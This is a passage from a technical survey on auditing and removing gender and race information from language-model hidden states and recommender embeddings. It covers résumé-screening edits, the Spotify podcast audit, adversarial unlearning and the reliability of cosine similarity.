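Karvonen and Marks had access to the internals of four open models, so they could try to stop them from using race and gender. They found the directions in a separate set of short, AI-written decision scenarios, and then edited the models while they read the real résumés. For race, the method works as follows at each layer:

1. Average the hidden states over texts about White people and over texts about Black people, to get r₊ and r₋.
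2. Subtract r₋ from r₊ and divide each entry by its standard deviation, so that entries that vary a lot don't dominate. Rescale the result to length 1. This is the attribute direction, u.
3. Find the neutral point halfway between the two averages along this direction: b = ½(r₊ · u + r₋ · u).
4. Move every new hidden state v to the neutral point: new v = v − (v · u − b)u.

Suppose r₊ is (4, 9), r₋ is (1, 1), and the standard deviations are 1 and 2. The difference between r₊ and r₋ is (3, 8), which becomes (3, 4) when divided by the standard deviations, so u = (0.6, 0.8). The dot products of r₊ and r₋ with u are 9.6 and 1.4, so b = 5.5. A hidden state of (5, 10) has a dot product of 11 with u, which is 5.5 above b. The edit subtracts 5.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.3, 4.4), leaving (1.7, 5.6), whose dot product with u is 5.5.

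The method does the same for gender and applies both edits at every token and every layer. Moving the states to a midpoint is gentler than setting the dot product to zero, which stopped the Gemma-3 models from giving valid answers.

The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to less than 1. Karvonen and Marks measured any loss of general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The table also shows how often each model recommended an interview in the realistic setting.

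| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to correcting the bias, but that can't fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B. If two groups differ by 12 points and the edit moves both to a rate between their old ones, the overall average changes by at most 6 points. Even with a second 12-point gap for gender, the limit would be 12 points. This model's rate rose by 13.5, so the edit apparently also made it more lenient. In the simple prompts, where there was little bias to correct, no model's rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

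### What the edited direction stands for

The best evidence that the direction represents race comes from a test without names. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous résumés and added an affiliation with either a historically Black university (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one nearby (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the Black universities. The edit greatly reduced this gap too, although the researchers had found the direction in texts that mentioned neither résumés nor these universities. An arbitrary direction would be unlikely to work in both settings. In earlier research that Karvonen and Marks cite, a race direction learned from one kind of prompt worked poorly on others.

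Their method also avoids the problem that Tanyel and Ayvaz describe, because they computed the direction as a difference between averages and did not optimize it to have a large effect on the output.

The direction contains whatever differs between the two sets of texts. Names can suggest social class or age as well as race, and a university suggests prestige, so the models might partly have been reacting to those. The gap could also shrink because a model accepts more candidates of every race, since a model that accepts everyone has no gap. Gemma-3 12B did become more likely to accept candidates.

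A successful edit doesn't show that the model no longer represents race, either. In the worked example, the edit moves the two group averages to (1.54, 5.72) and (3.46, 4.28). They now match along u but still differ in another direction, so by the theorem in *LEACE* a linear probe could still tell the groups apart. This happens because dividing by the standard deviations tilts u away from the line between the original averages. The model may not use the remaining difference when it makes hiring decisions, or it may use it in a task that nobody has tested.

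A more demanding test would edit race and gender separately. If the race direction represents race specifically, editing it alone should close the racial gap and leave the gender gap mostly unchanged, while editing an unrelated direction by the same amount should close neither gap. If the race edit closed both gaps, the direction would probably represent something broader, such as the model's tendency to favour groups it associates with discrimination.

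## How is bias found in a recommender's embeddings?

An auditor of a language model can start from matched pairs, such as "he" and "she" or two sentences that differ only in a name. Users of a recommender can't be paired this way, because no man on Spotify has a female counterpart with the same tastes who differs only in gender. The auditor has to find a gender direction by comparing unmatched groups of men and women, then check that it reflects gender and not some other difference between the groups.

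Beattie and colleagues developed methods for finding bias in a recommender's embeddings and tried them on one of Spotify's podcast recommenders. The model selects a pool of podcasts for each user, and other parts of the system then rank those podcasts. It is a neural network that imitates a latent factor model, and it learns from users' details, podcast ID numbers and records of how users responded to podcasts.

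The audit covered 9,500 men and 9,500 women in the United States and 31,181 English-language podcasts. Beattie and colleagues compared sports and true crime podcasts because earlier research had found that most sports listeners were men and most true crime listeners were women, which Spotify's data confirmed. The researchers trained the model twice, once with the user's gender as an input and once without it, to see how much the vectors would reveal about gender from listening alone.

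### Three ways to find a gender direction

The simplest attribute direction is the average of the men's vectors minus the average of the women's vectors. It is easy to interpret, but it ignores how much people vary within each group.

A linear classifier takes into account how much each entry of the users' vectors varies within each gender. Beattie and colleagues trained one on 12,000 users to predict gender, and used its weights as the gender direction. This direction can differ from the one given by subtracting the average vectors. Suppose the averages for men and women differ by (3, 1), which points mostly along the first entry. If the first entry varies widely within each gender and the second hardly varies, the classifier will rely mostly on the second, because it separates the groups more reliably.

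Beattie and colleagues also trained classifiers on only the most stereotyped users, meaning the 200 or 2,500 men and women whose vectors lay furthest along the average-difference direction.

The remaining method, which Bolukbasi and colleagues used on words, takes the first principal component of the differences between paired vectors. Since the users did not come in natural pairs, Beattie and colleagues paired men and women at random.

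### Why random pairs failed

A small example shows the problem. Let the first entry of each vector reflect gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and the second reflect a preference for comedy over news, which ranges from −5 to 5 in both genders. Four random pairs might give these differences:

| Man | Woman | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | (−1, −5) | (2, 10) |
| (1, −5) | (−1, 5) | (2, −10) |
| (1, 5) | (−1, 5) | (2, 0) |
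| (1, −5) | (−1, −5) | (2, 0) |

The average difference is (2, 0), which is the gender direction. But the first principal component is the direction in which the differences are largest overall. The squares of the first entries add up to 16 and those of the second entries to 200, so this component separates comedy from news. Standard principal component analysis also begins by subtracting the average, which here would remove the gender difference and leave only differences in taste.

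Word pairs mostly avoid this because "he" and "she" differ in little except gender. In the Spotify data, the random-pair direction was nearly perpendicular to all the others, with cosine similarities of at most 0.11. The average-difference direction and the main classifier's direction were much closer to each other, with a cosine similarity of 0.79 when the model used gender and 0.89 when it did not.

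Beattie and colleagues recommend three significance tests before anyone uses a direction:

- Men's and women's vectors should have different cosine similarities to it.
- Users' vectors should have different cosine similarities to it than to a random direction.
- Users' vectors should have different cosine similarities to it than random vectors do.

The random-pair direction passed the first two tests and failed the third. All the other directions passed all three, whether or not the model had used gender. With thousands of users, even a direction only slightly related to gender can produce a significant difference between men and women, so passing the first test means little. Checking whether several methods find similar directions is more informative. This check also exposed a weakness in the classifier trained on the 400 most stereotyped users. The classifier's direction had a cosine similarity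 of 0.98 to the average difference when the model used gender, but only 0.38 when it did not.

### How much the vectors reveal

The classifiers are also probes, so their accuracy on held-out users shows how easily someone could read gender from the vectors. With equal numbers of men and women, guessing would be right half the time.

| What the probe used | Model trained with gender | Model trained without gender |
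|---|---|---|
| User vectors, trained on 12,000 users | 99.3% | 82.9% |
| User vectors, trained on the 5,000 most stereotyped users | 96.4% | 81.5% |
| User vectors, trained on the 400 most stereotyped users | 96.0% | 73.6% |
| Average vector of a user's top three podcasts | 83.2% | 82.9% |

The 99.3% is unsurprising, since the model received each user's gender as an input. The 82.9% is more important for an audit because that model never received gender. Deleting the gender column therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's vectors are gender-blind.

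The last row concerns podcast vectors, which Spotify might pass on to other teams. A probe could predict a listener's gender from three podcasts about 83% of the time. Removing gender from training barely changed its accuracy, but the share of women it misclassified as men fell from 17.9% to 11.3%, while the share of men it misclassified as women rose from 15.7% to 23.7%.

### Sports against true crime

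Beattie and colleagues adapted WEAT to measure the podcasts' gender association. Each podcast's score is its average cosine similarity to women's vectors minus its average similarity to men's. The effect size between true crime and sports was 1.81 when the model used gender and 1.78 when it did not.

Removing gender reduced the unstandardised gap between the genres by about 21%, from 612 to 481. The effect size shows almost none of this reduction because, as in WEAT, it hardly changes if all the scores shrink together. An auditor checking whether a fix has worked should report both measures.

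The 612 is the difference between the sum of the true-crime podcasts' scores, 91, and the sum of the sports podcasts' scores, −521. Beattie and colleagues conclude from these sums that sports podcasts are much more strongly gendered, but the size of each sum also depends on how many podcasts the genre has. The precision and recall they report for classifying the two genres imply there were about 3.4 times as many sports podcasts as true-crime ones. The association per podcast was therefore about 1.7 times as strong for sports, rather than the 5.7 times given by the ratio of the sums.

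The other measure adapts RIPA and avoids this problem by averaging. It is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of a genre's podcasts and a chosen gender direction, so unlike RIPA, it ignores vector length. In the table, a positive value means the genre leans female, and a negative value means it leans male.

| Gender direction | Model used gender | True crime | Sports | Effect size |
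|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference | Yes | 0.138 | −0.234 | 1.81 |
| Average difference | No | 0.129 | −0.209 | 1.78 |
| Classifier, 12,000 users | Yes | 0.132 | −0.142 | 1.69 |
| Classifier, 12,000 users | No | 0.182 | −0.141 | 1.77 |
| Classifier, 400 most stereotyped users | Yes | 0.118 | −0.239 | 1.79 |
| Classifier, 400 most stereotyped users | No | 0.115 | −0.062 | 1.34 |
| Random pairs | Yes | 0.012 | −0.061 | 0.49 |
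| Random pairs | No | 0.054 | −0.151 | 1.43 |

Which genre looks more gendered depends on the direction used to measure it. Sports leans further than true crime along the average-difference direction. The two lean about equally along the main classifier's direction when the model uses gender, but true crime leans further when it doesn't.

The most worrying result is in the last row, where the random-pair direction separates the two genres with an effect size of 1.43 despite having almost nothing to do with gender. Podcasts in the same genre have similar vectors, so sports and true crime will probably be far apart along many directions. The permutation test can't show whether the separation is related to gender, because it reshuffles podcasts between the genres and so tests only whether the genres differ. A better control would reshuffle the gender labels among the users, rebuild the direction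 each time, and check whether the real labels give a much larger effect than the shuffled ones.

### Comparing the vectors with real audiences

Better evidence that the podcast vectors encode gender comes from comparing them with the podcasts' actual audiences. Beattie and colleagues trained probes to predict gender from user vectors, then ran them on podcast vectors. The main probe was not trained on any podcast vectors or audience figures. When the model used gender, this probe labelled 71% of podcasts with a 50–60% female audience as "female", and 95% of those with a 70–80% female audience. The share labelled "male" rose from 52% of podcasts with a 50–60% male audience to 87% of those with a 70–80% male audience.

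When the model did not use gender, the probe labeled many more podcasts "female", including 70% of those with a small male majority. Beattie and colleagues suggest that the vectors may distinguish "male" from "not male" instead of male from female. A simpler explanation may be that the probe's constant, which sets the point where it switches from one answer to the other, suits users' vectors but not podcasts' vectors. Ranking the podcasts by score would test this, because the constant doesn't affect their order.

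Beattie's doctoral dissertation, *Sensitive Attribute Association Bias in Latent Factor Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), extends the earlier methods to age, which has more than two groups. It also examines how repeated retraining can reinforce an association, and possible ways to reduce it.

### Training the gender out of user vectors

A recommender can still infer gender from users' behaviour after the gender input is deleted. Adversarial training is meant to remove this inferred information. While the recommender learns, a second network is trained to predict each user's gender from their vector, and the recommender's training adjusts the vector to make this prediction harder.

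Resheff, Elazar and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations*, introduced the method to recommenders. At each step, they update a user's vector p as follows:

new p = p − α(∇R − λ∇G)

∇R is the rate at which the recommendation error changes with each entry of p, and ∇G is the same rate for the error in predicting gender. The step size is α, and λ sets how much weight the system gives to hiding gender. Suppose that raising one entry increases the recommendation error at a rate of 2 and the gender error at a rate of 3, and that α is 0.1. With λ = 0, the system lowers the entry by 0.2, which improves the recommendations. With λ = 0.5, it lowers the entry by only 0.1 × (2 − 1.5) = 0.05. With λ = 1, it raises the entry by 0.1, which makes gender harder to predict but worsens the recommendations. Meanwhile, the second network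 keeps learning to predict gender from the altered vectors.

Resheff and colleagues also prove that the predictions of an accurate enough recommender must contain some information about any attribute that influences people's choices. Suppose there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a user will watch a film, as with a fair coin toss, and that knowing the user's gender would reduce it to 0.9 bits. If the predictions removed more than 0.9 bits and contained no information about gender, then the predictions and gender together would remove more than one bit, which is impossible. The predictions must therefore contain some information about gender, and so must the user vectors they are computed from.

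The paper concludes that any meaningful recommender leaks, but the theorem doesn't prove this. In this example, the theorem applies only to a recommender that removes 90% of the uncertainty about people's choices, and few predict that well. A recommender that removes 30% could in principle reveal nothing about gender, but whether it can do so without losing accuracy has to be tested.

Later studies applied the method to another kind of recommender, the variational autoencoder, which compresses a user's whole history into a short vector and then tries to rebuild the history from it. *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training* (Ganhör, Penz and colleagues, 2022) removed gender. *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (Escobedo, Ganhör and colleagues, 2024) removed gender and age together.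 Both studies used film ratings from MovieLens and listening records from the music site Last.fm.

The table shows how well an attacker could predict a user's details from the vectors. The studies by Ganhör and by Escobedo use balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for men and for women. They measure recommendation quality with NDCG, a ranking score from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for relevant items near the top. Resheff and colleagues instead report how often the top ten included the last film a user watched, which they had held back.

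| Study and data | Attribute | Attacker before | Attacker after | Guessing | Recommendation quality, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resheff, films | Gender | 77.0% | 71.3% | 71.7% | 3.05%, 2.88% |
| Resheff, films | Age group | 41.3% | 34.3% | 34.7% | 3.05%, 2.88% |
| Ganhör, films | Gender | 70.7% | 57.2% | 50% | 0.621, 0.593 |
| Ganhör, music | Gender | 71.7% | 60.9% | 50% | 0.211, 0.206 |
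| Escobedo, films | Gender | 69.8% | 57.1% | 50% | 0.627, 0.612 |
| Escobedo, music | Gender | 67.0% | 52.8% | 50% | 0.475, 0.459 |

Resheff and colleagues' result does not prove that all gender information was removed, because 71.7% of their users were men. An attacker would guess "man" for every user, and score 71.7%, even if the vectors showed that some users were much more likely than others to be women, as long as that chance never exceeded 50%. Balanced accuracy is a stricter test, and it showed that some gender information remained in all four cases.

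The method can also make gender easier to predict. Resheff and colleagues found this with vectors of 50 entries and λ = 1 (86.0%, against 77.8% in the ordinary recommender), probably because training had become unstable. Ganhör and colleagues trained a new attacker on the finished vectors, and it consistently did better than the network they had used during training. A company that judged success by the network it trained against would therefore overestimate how much information it had removed.

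The drop in recommendation quality is small and partly uncertain. The 0.621 for films comes from the best version of the ordinary recommender. Ganhör and colleagues also trained an ordinary recommender for the full schedule, as they had mostly done with the adversarial one, and it scored 0.591, slightly below the adversarial model's 0.593. Much of the apparent drop may therefore come from training for too long.

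Removing one attribute does little to remove another. When Escobedo and colleagues removed only age from the film vectors, the attacker's balanced accuracy for gender fell only from 69.8% to 69.3%. Removing both age and gender raised the typical error in predicting age from about 8.7 to 10.1 years. In the music data, the error was about 5 years before and after removal, perhaps because the listening data contained little information about age.

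Users' activity levels, as well as their tastes, give clues to their gender. In Ganhör and colleagues' data, men averaged 174 film ratings and women 144. For music, men averaged 153 tracks and women 101. An attacker could therefore get some of its accuracy from how active people are, which has little to do with stereotypes. An auditor could check for this by comparing men and women with equally long histories.

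*Encoded but Exposed* (Beková and Alves, 2026) cites newer defences, published in 2025 and 2026, for removing attributes after training and for protecting federated recommenders, which learn without collecting everyone's data in one place.

Making gender harder to predict is also different from making recommendations less stereotyped. Resheff and colleagues hoped their method would do both by forcing the system to rely on information more personal than a demographic profile, but they left testing this with users to future work.

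### Sparse autoencoders on recommenders

A gender direction gives each podcast's or user's vector a single score. A sparse autoencoder could in principle break that vector into readable parts and show which tastes make up the score. Researchers have recently begun trying this on recommenders, mostly to explain or steer recommendations.

Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, came close to a gender audit. They trained a latent factor model on customers' ratings of Amazon Fashion products, counting any rating as a sign of interest. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 50 features on the model's item vectors. The autoencoder has to rebuild each vector from its first five features alone, then from its first ten, and so on. This should push the early features towards broad concepts and leave details to the later ones. A language model then named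 the features.

Six features responded mainly to women's clothing, underwear and shoes. Alfasi and colleagues multiplied these features' activations by 1.5 or by 0.5 and examined the top 50 recommendations for 50 users. Women's products made up 53% of the recommendations originally, 54% with the features turned up and 52% with them turned down. About 97% of the recommended products stayed the same. The shifts go in the expected direction but are so small that the features can't be called a control for gender without a comparison with six randomly chosen features.

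Categories such as "women's clothing" are also features of products. A dress belongs to that category whoever buys it, and the dataset contains no information about customers' gender. The experiment therefore can't show whether the recommender treats women differently from men. An auditor would need customers' genders to find out, for example, whether women who mostly buy running shoes still get recommendations for lingerie.

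Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, studied users instead of items. The researchers, who work at Amazon, argue that a user's embedding is approximately a weighted sum of a few patterns of behaviour:

u ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

For a user who is mainly a dog lover and partly a new parent, the weights might be 0.7 and 0.3. The sum is exact on average if the system builds the user's embedding by averaging the embeddings of their purchases, and only approximate for more complex models.

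To test whether a sparse autoencoder could find such patterns, Kozaczuk and colleagues had a language model write purchase histories for 100,000 invented users, each with a known mix of patterns from a set of 75. They trained a recommender on these histories, and the autoencoder recovered 73 of the 75 patterns from the recommender's user embeddings.

They then searched real users' embeddings with plain-language queries such as "new parent". One language model named the features, and another picked out those that matched the query. For two life events, having a child and moving house, the top-ranked users were on average 5.3 times as likely to have reported the event as users in the data overall.

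This study used sensitive attributes to check its method, not to look for bias. Its film searches relied on titles, and the researchers wanted to rule out that the language model was simply matching titles to queries, so they also searched for 14 groups of users defined by age, gender or occupation. The average AUC was 0.58 for one recommender and 0.60 for another, compared with 0.54 for a method based only on the text of film titles. The named features therefore carry some demographic information, but a probe trained on labelled users might find much more in the embeddings, because this method uses no labelled examples.

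Kozaczuk and colleagues warn that the same tool makes sensitive traits easier to infer for anyone who has the embeddings and some users' histories. A company can also use the named features to find such traits and remove them, but it should still run an ordinary probe afterwards, because a trait can be spread over many features with harmless names.

### Item embeddings made from text

Many recommenders now also use a language model to turn an item's description into an embedding, so a new podcast can have a useful embedding before anyone has played it.

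Companies sometimes share such embeddings with outside firms because they believe nobody can read them. Beková and Alves tested that belief with films and books. Their attacker has the embeddings without titles, knows which language model produced them, and has a public catalogue. The attacker runs each catalogue entry through the same model and uses cosine similarity to find the closest match among the untitled embeddings.

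The attack's success is measured by its mean reciprocal rank. An attempt scores 1 if the right film comes first on the attacker's list, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on. With 1,000 films and one common embedding model, the average was 0.91 when the company had embedded only plot descriptions and the attacker had only titles. It was 0.79 when the attacker had descriptions from a different source. Rewriting the company's descriptions without names or titles reduced these scores to 0.15 and 0.46 respectively, but also made the embeddings worse at predicting ratings.

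Identifying items can lead to identifying people. Suppose the attacker knows that someone gave five stars to one film and two stars to another. For each anonymous user in the company's data, the attacker finds the user's five-star film most similar to the first film and two-star film most similar to the second, then adds the two similarities. A user with close matches for both might score 0.95 + 0.90 = 1.85, while a user with poor matches might score 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90. Beková and Alves found that a few ratings were often enough to pick out the right person and so reveal the rest of that person's history.

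They did not test whether the embeddings reveal gender or any other demographic attribute. But someone who has a person's history can often infer gender from it, as the Spotify results show. Text embeddings may also bring in stereotypes unrelated to the audience. If a language model associates engineering with men, the embedding of a podcast about bridges could lean male before anyone has listened to it. An auditor can check for this with ordinary association tests, because the items are text and can again be compared with words like "he" and "she".

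### Preference or stereotype?

An audit might confirm that true-crime podcasts lie closer to women's vectors. Beattie and colleagues ask when a company should act on such a finding, but they leave the question open.

The argument for leaving the association alone is that more women than men chose to listen to true crime, so a recommender that ignored this difference would show many people podcasts they like less. Removing gender information also doesn't make recommendations neutral. About 72% of the users in the MovieLens data are men, so a system that can't distinguish women's tastes may fall back on average tastes, which mostly reflect men's. Ganhör and colleagues repeated women's records during training to balance the groups, but a company that skipped this step could make its recommendations worse for women while trying to make them fairer.

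One reason to correct the bias is that a recommender that relies on gender will work worst for people whose listening doesn't fit the pattern for their gender. In the Spotify data, the probe misclassified the gender of about one in six users based on their top three podcasts. Relying on gender may also change what people listen to. Beattie and colleagues see the harm as pushing users towards gendered habits they would not otherwise have had. If the recommender shows women more true crime, they will play more of it and the next version of the model will learn from those plays, so the company will have partly created the preference it says it is serving.

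Both sides can agree that the system should recommend more true crime to a woman who plays it every day. They disagree about what defaults it should use for someone when it has little evidence, and about how much weight it should give to evidence that its own recommendations helped create. Three checks could narrow the disagreement.

If the model takes gender as an input, an auditor can change a user's recorded gender, keep the listening history the same, and compare the recommendations. Beattie and colleagues plan to create counterfactual users this way. A large change would mean the system treats two people with identical habits differently, which is hard to defend as serving their preferences. This check is impossible for a model that only infers gender from behaviour.

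An auditor can also compare what people choose with what the system recommends to them. If sports makes up 20% of women's listening when they search for podcasts themselves but only 5% of their recommendations, the system is exaggerating the difference between women and men. Raising the recommended share to 20% would correct the exaggeration while still reflecting the difference in what women and men choose.

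To find out whether the system created the preference, the company would have to run an experiment. It could show sports podcasts to a random sample of women who would not normally see them, and true crime podcasts to a random sample of men. If people in these samples rarely play the podcasts, the recommender's predictions were probably right. If they play them much more often than predicted, the model underestimated their interest because they had rarely been shown such podcasts.

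## Do similarity scores between recommender embeddings mean anything?

Spotify's podcast association scores are differences between average cosines, but latent factor models usually learn their vectors by fitting dot products. Training can therefore determine how strongly a model recommends each podcast to each user without determining the angles between the vectors. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) showed that under one common training objective, embeddings with very different cosines can produce exactly the same recommendations.

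### The same recommendations with different cosines

Let's say two podcasts have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has the vector (2, 1). The user's scores for the podcasts are the dot products 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 − 1 = 1. If we multiply the second entry of the user's vector by 10 and divide the second entry of both podcasts' vectors by 10, the changes cancel out in every dot product. The scores stay the same, but the angle between the podcasts' vectors changes.

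| Version | User | First podcast | Second podcast | Scores | Cosine between podcasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| Second entry rescaled | (2, 10) | (1, 0.1) | (1, −0.1) | 3 and 1 | 0.98 |
| First entry rescaled | (20, 1) | (0.1, 1) | (0.1, −1) | 3 and 1 | −0.98 |

In the second row, the podcasts' vectors have a dot product of 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 and each has length √1.01, so their cosine is 0.99 / 1.01 ≈ 0.98. Depending on the row, an auditor would call the podcasts unrelated, nearly identical or nearly opposite, although the user gets the same recommendations in every row.

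Whether a recommender has this freedom depends on what its training minimises. Steck and colleagues study a model that starts from a table X, with a row for each user and a column for each item. It learns two vectors for each item, which form the rows of two matrices, A and B. An item's embedding is its row of B. A user's embedding is the sum of the A vectors of the items they have played, which is a row of XA. The predicted scores are XABᵀ. Two objectives are common:

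first objective = ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

second objective = ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Here ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. The first term in each objective is the prediction error. The other term, weighted by λ, penalises large entries, which helps keep the model from fitting noise.

In the first objective, A and B appear only as the product ABᵀ. Let D be an invertible diagonal matrix, which multiplies each entry of a vector by its own factor. Replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged, so every choice of D gives an equally good solution.

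The second objective penalises the user and item vectors separately, so stretching either increases the penalty. With a second user at (2, −1), whose scores for the two podcasts are 1 and 3, the squared entries of all four original vectors add up to 14. Multiplying the users' second entries by 10 and dividing the podcasts' by 10 raises the total to about 210. If the scores stay fixed, the lowest possible total is 12, with the podcasts at (1.41, 1) and (1.41, −1) and the users at the same two points. The cosine between the podcasts is then (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33.

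This answer is unique for a given λ but changes with λ. If the four scores are the data and λ is 1, Steck and colleagues' formula for the second objective gives a cosine of 0.5. Engineers usually choose λ for its effect on prediction accuracy, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether the resulting cosines measure similarity well.

Engineers cannot easily avoid the first objective. It is equivalent to training a linear model with some of its inputs randomly hidden, and it often predicts held-out data better than the second. In an extreme case, where the vectors have as many entries as there are items, some choice of D makes the cosine between every pair of different items 0, so each item counts as similar only to itself.

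Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups. Three reasonable rescalings of the same trained model gave very different results for which items were similar. They used simulated data because they knew of no good measure of true similarity for real items, so their experiment doesn't show how misleading cosine similarities are in any working recommender.

### Other changes that leave the recommendations alone

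Word embeddings have the same problem. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) pointed out that older methods such as word2vec and GloVe also fit only products of two sets of vectors. Transforming one set by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse doesn't change the fit, but it changes the cosines unless the matrix only rotates, reflects or uniformly scales the vectors. For vectors with d entries, that leaves d(d + 1)/2 − 1 independent ways to change the cosines without changing the fit, or 5,049 when d is 100.

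The association tests on GloVe still have value. Their results repeatedly matched those of psychology studies, which would be unlikely if the angles between the trained vectors carried no information. Training settles on one of the possible solutions, and that solution can be informative even though the objective did not require it.

Many recommenders also give the same probabilities if the same vector is added to every item, as Cheng (2026) explains in *A Rank-One Popularity Component in Dot-Product Recommender Scores*. These recommenders turn a user's scores into probabilities with a softmax, which depends only on the differences between the scores. If both podcasts in the example move by (3, 0), to (4, 1) and (4, −1), the first user's scores for them become 9 and 7. The gap is still 2, but the cosine similarity between the podcasts rises from 0 to 0.88. *Recommendations with Sparse Comparison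 Data* (2025) describes the same property in models that learn from which of two items a person prefers.

Separate penalties fix the scale only if training comes close to the best solution. Cheng checked this with a measure of how unequal the user and item vectors are, where 0 means perfectly balanced and 1 is the maximum. In simulations with equal penalties on both sides, the imbalance was 0.002 when items differed moderately in popularity and 0.08 when they differed strongly. On shopping logs from Alibaba it was 0.858, but that figure is weak evidence about penalties. The Alibaba model normalised its vectors to the same length and had 20,000 items but only 1,413 users, so the two sides could hardly have balanced.

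### What happens to a bias score

Let a man's vector be (2, 1), a woman's (1, 2) and a podcast's (1, 1). The model predicts a score of 3 for the podcast for both people. The podcast's cosine to the man minus its cosine to the woman is 0, so it has no gender lean by this measure. Rescaling the second entry as before changes this difference to +0.14, and rescaling the first changes it to −0.14. This happens because rescaling preserves the dot products but changes the vector lengths that divide them in the cosines. The podcast can therefore seem neutral, male-leaning or female-leaning while the recommender predicts the same score for both people.

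Other audit measures fare better:

| Measure | Unchanged by rescaling? |
|---|---|
| A user's predicted scores and the resulting ranking | Yes |
| Average predicted score among men minus the average among women | Yes |
| Accuracy of an unregularised linear probe, trained and tested on user vectors | Yes |
| The same probe applied to item vectors | No |
| Cosine between two users, two items, or a user and an item | No |
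| Difference between average cosines, as in the podcast association scores | No |

The measure in the second row is a natural replacement for the cosine score. It equals v · (m − w), where v is the podcast's vector and m and w are the average vectors of men and women. It uses the average-difference direction from the Spotify audit but doesn't divide by any vector lengths.

Cheng shows that the ideal score in a softmax model has three parts: one that reflects how much more likely the user is to play the item than users in general, the logarithm of the item's popularity, and a constant for each user. Subtracting the women's average score from the men's cancels the popularity term. The user constants may not cancel, but they add the same amount to every podcast's gap. An auditor of such a model should therefore compare the gaps of two genres and not read much into whether a single podcast's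 gap is positive or negative.

A linear probe predicts gender from w · u + b, where w is now the probe's weights and u is a user's vector. If every user vector becomes Du, the weights D⁻¹w give exactly the same predictions, so the best possible probe is as accurate as before. This holds only if training doesn't penalize the probe's weights. If one entry of the vectors shrinks to a tenth of its size, its weight must grow tenfold to compensate, and a penalty on the square of that weight grows a hundredfold. Beattie and colleagues used a linear support vector classifier, which includes such a penalty, so rescaling could change its accuracy somewhat.

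They also ran the probe trained on user vectors on podcast vectors. Rescaling can change these results because it shrinks podcast vectors where it stretches user vectors. In the small example, the weights (1, −1) give the man 1, the woman −1 and the podcast 0. After the second entry is rescaled, the equivalent weights are (1, −0.1). The man and woman still get 1 and −1, but the podcast, now at (1, 0.1), gets 0.99 and is labeled male. At Spotify, however, the probe's labels did follow the podcasts' real audiences.

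Rescaling also affects sparse autoencoders, because it changes which reconstruction errors count as large. An autoencoder could therefore find different features in two versions of a recommender that make identical recommendations.

### Normalise the vectors or avoid the cosine?

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the result but attributes it to the training objective. If a model must keep every vector at length 1 during training, the optimiser can't stretch an entry, because that would break the constraint. Normalising after training is too late, because the angles already reflect the arbitrary scale set during training. Bouhsine lists recommenders trained on plain dot products among the systems where cosines are unsafe, and lists CLIP and sentence-transformers, a family of text-embedding models, as safe because they normalise during training.

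Bouhsine's claim that any rescaling pushes at least one item off length 1 is slightly too strong, because a stretch in one entry can make up for a shrinkage in another. For example, if two podcasts are at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), multiplying their first entries by √1.5 and their second by √0.5 moves them to (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). Both still have length 1, but their cosine has gone from 0 to 0.5. The argument still holds for most real recommenders, because their catalogues are large and varied, and no single rescaling could preserve the length of vectors pointing in so many directions.

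Normalising can make recommendations worse. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) compared training methods in eight recommendation set-ups, and training on cosines, which normalises both the user and item vectors, was never the best. The best method normalised only the user vectors or only the item vectors. These results come from a single random seed. If they hold up, a company that wants meaningful cosines between items might be able to normalise only the item vectors and lose little accuracy.

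Cosine training also isn't enough if the live system ranks by dot product. Atamaniuk (2026), in *Orthogonal Norm Growth in Two-Tower Retrieval*, explains why lengths then matter. A loss that depends only on cosines pushes a vector at right angles to itself. If the vector moves exactly that way, Pythagoras' theorem gives

new length² = old length² + step²

so each update makes it longer, and popular items get more updates. In one experiment, ranking by dot product instead of ignoring item length raised the share of the top 100 taken by the most popular 1% of items. The increase was 1.6 percentage points for films and 20.1 for books. A cosine audit of the book recommender would have missed this effect on exposure.

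Cain (2026) argues in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* that researchers should use only quantities that stay the same when a model's hidden states are transformed and the next layer is adjusted to compensate, or else state which coordinates they chose. Cain stretched the hidden states of a small image classifier up to 20 times as much in one direction as in another and made this adjustment. The predictions stayed the same, but about 37% of the pictures had a different nearest match by cosine similarity. Cain chose the transformations, so the experiment shows that such changes are possible but doesn't measure how much ordinary training runs differ.

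Cain's example of a stated choice is whitening, which transforms the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. That makes a cosine reproducible, but there is more than one reasonable way to do it. With the two podcasts and two users from the first example:

| Choice | Cosine between the podcasts |
|---|---|
| Whiten the podcast vectors | 0 |
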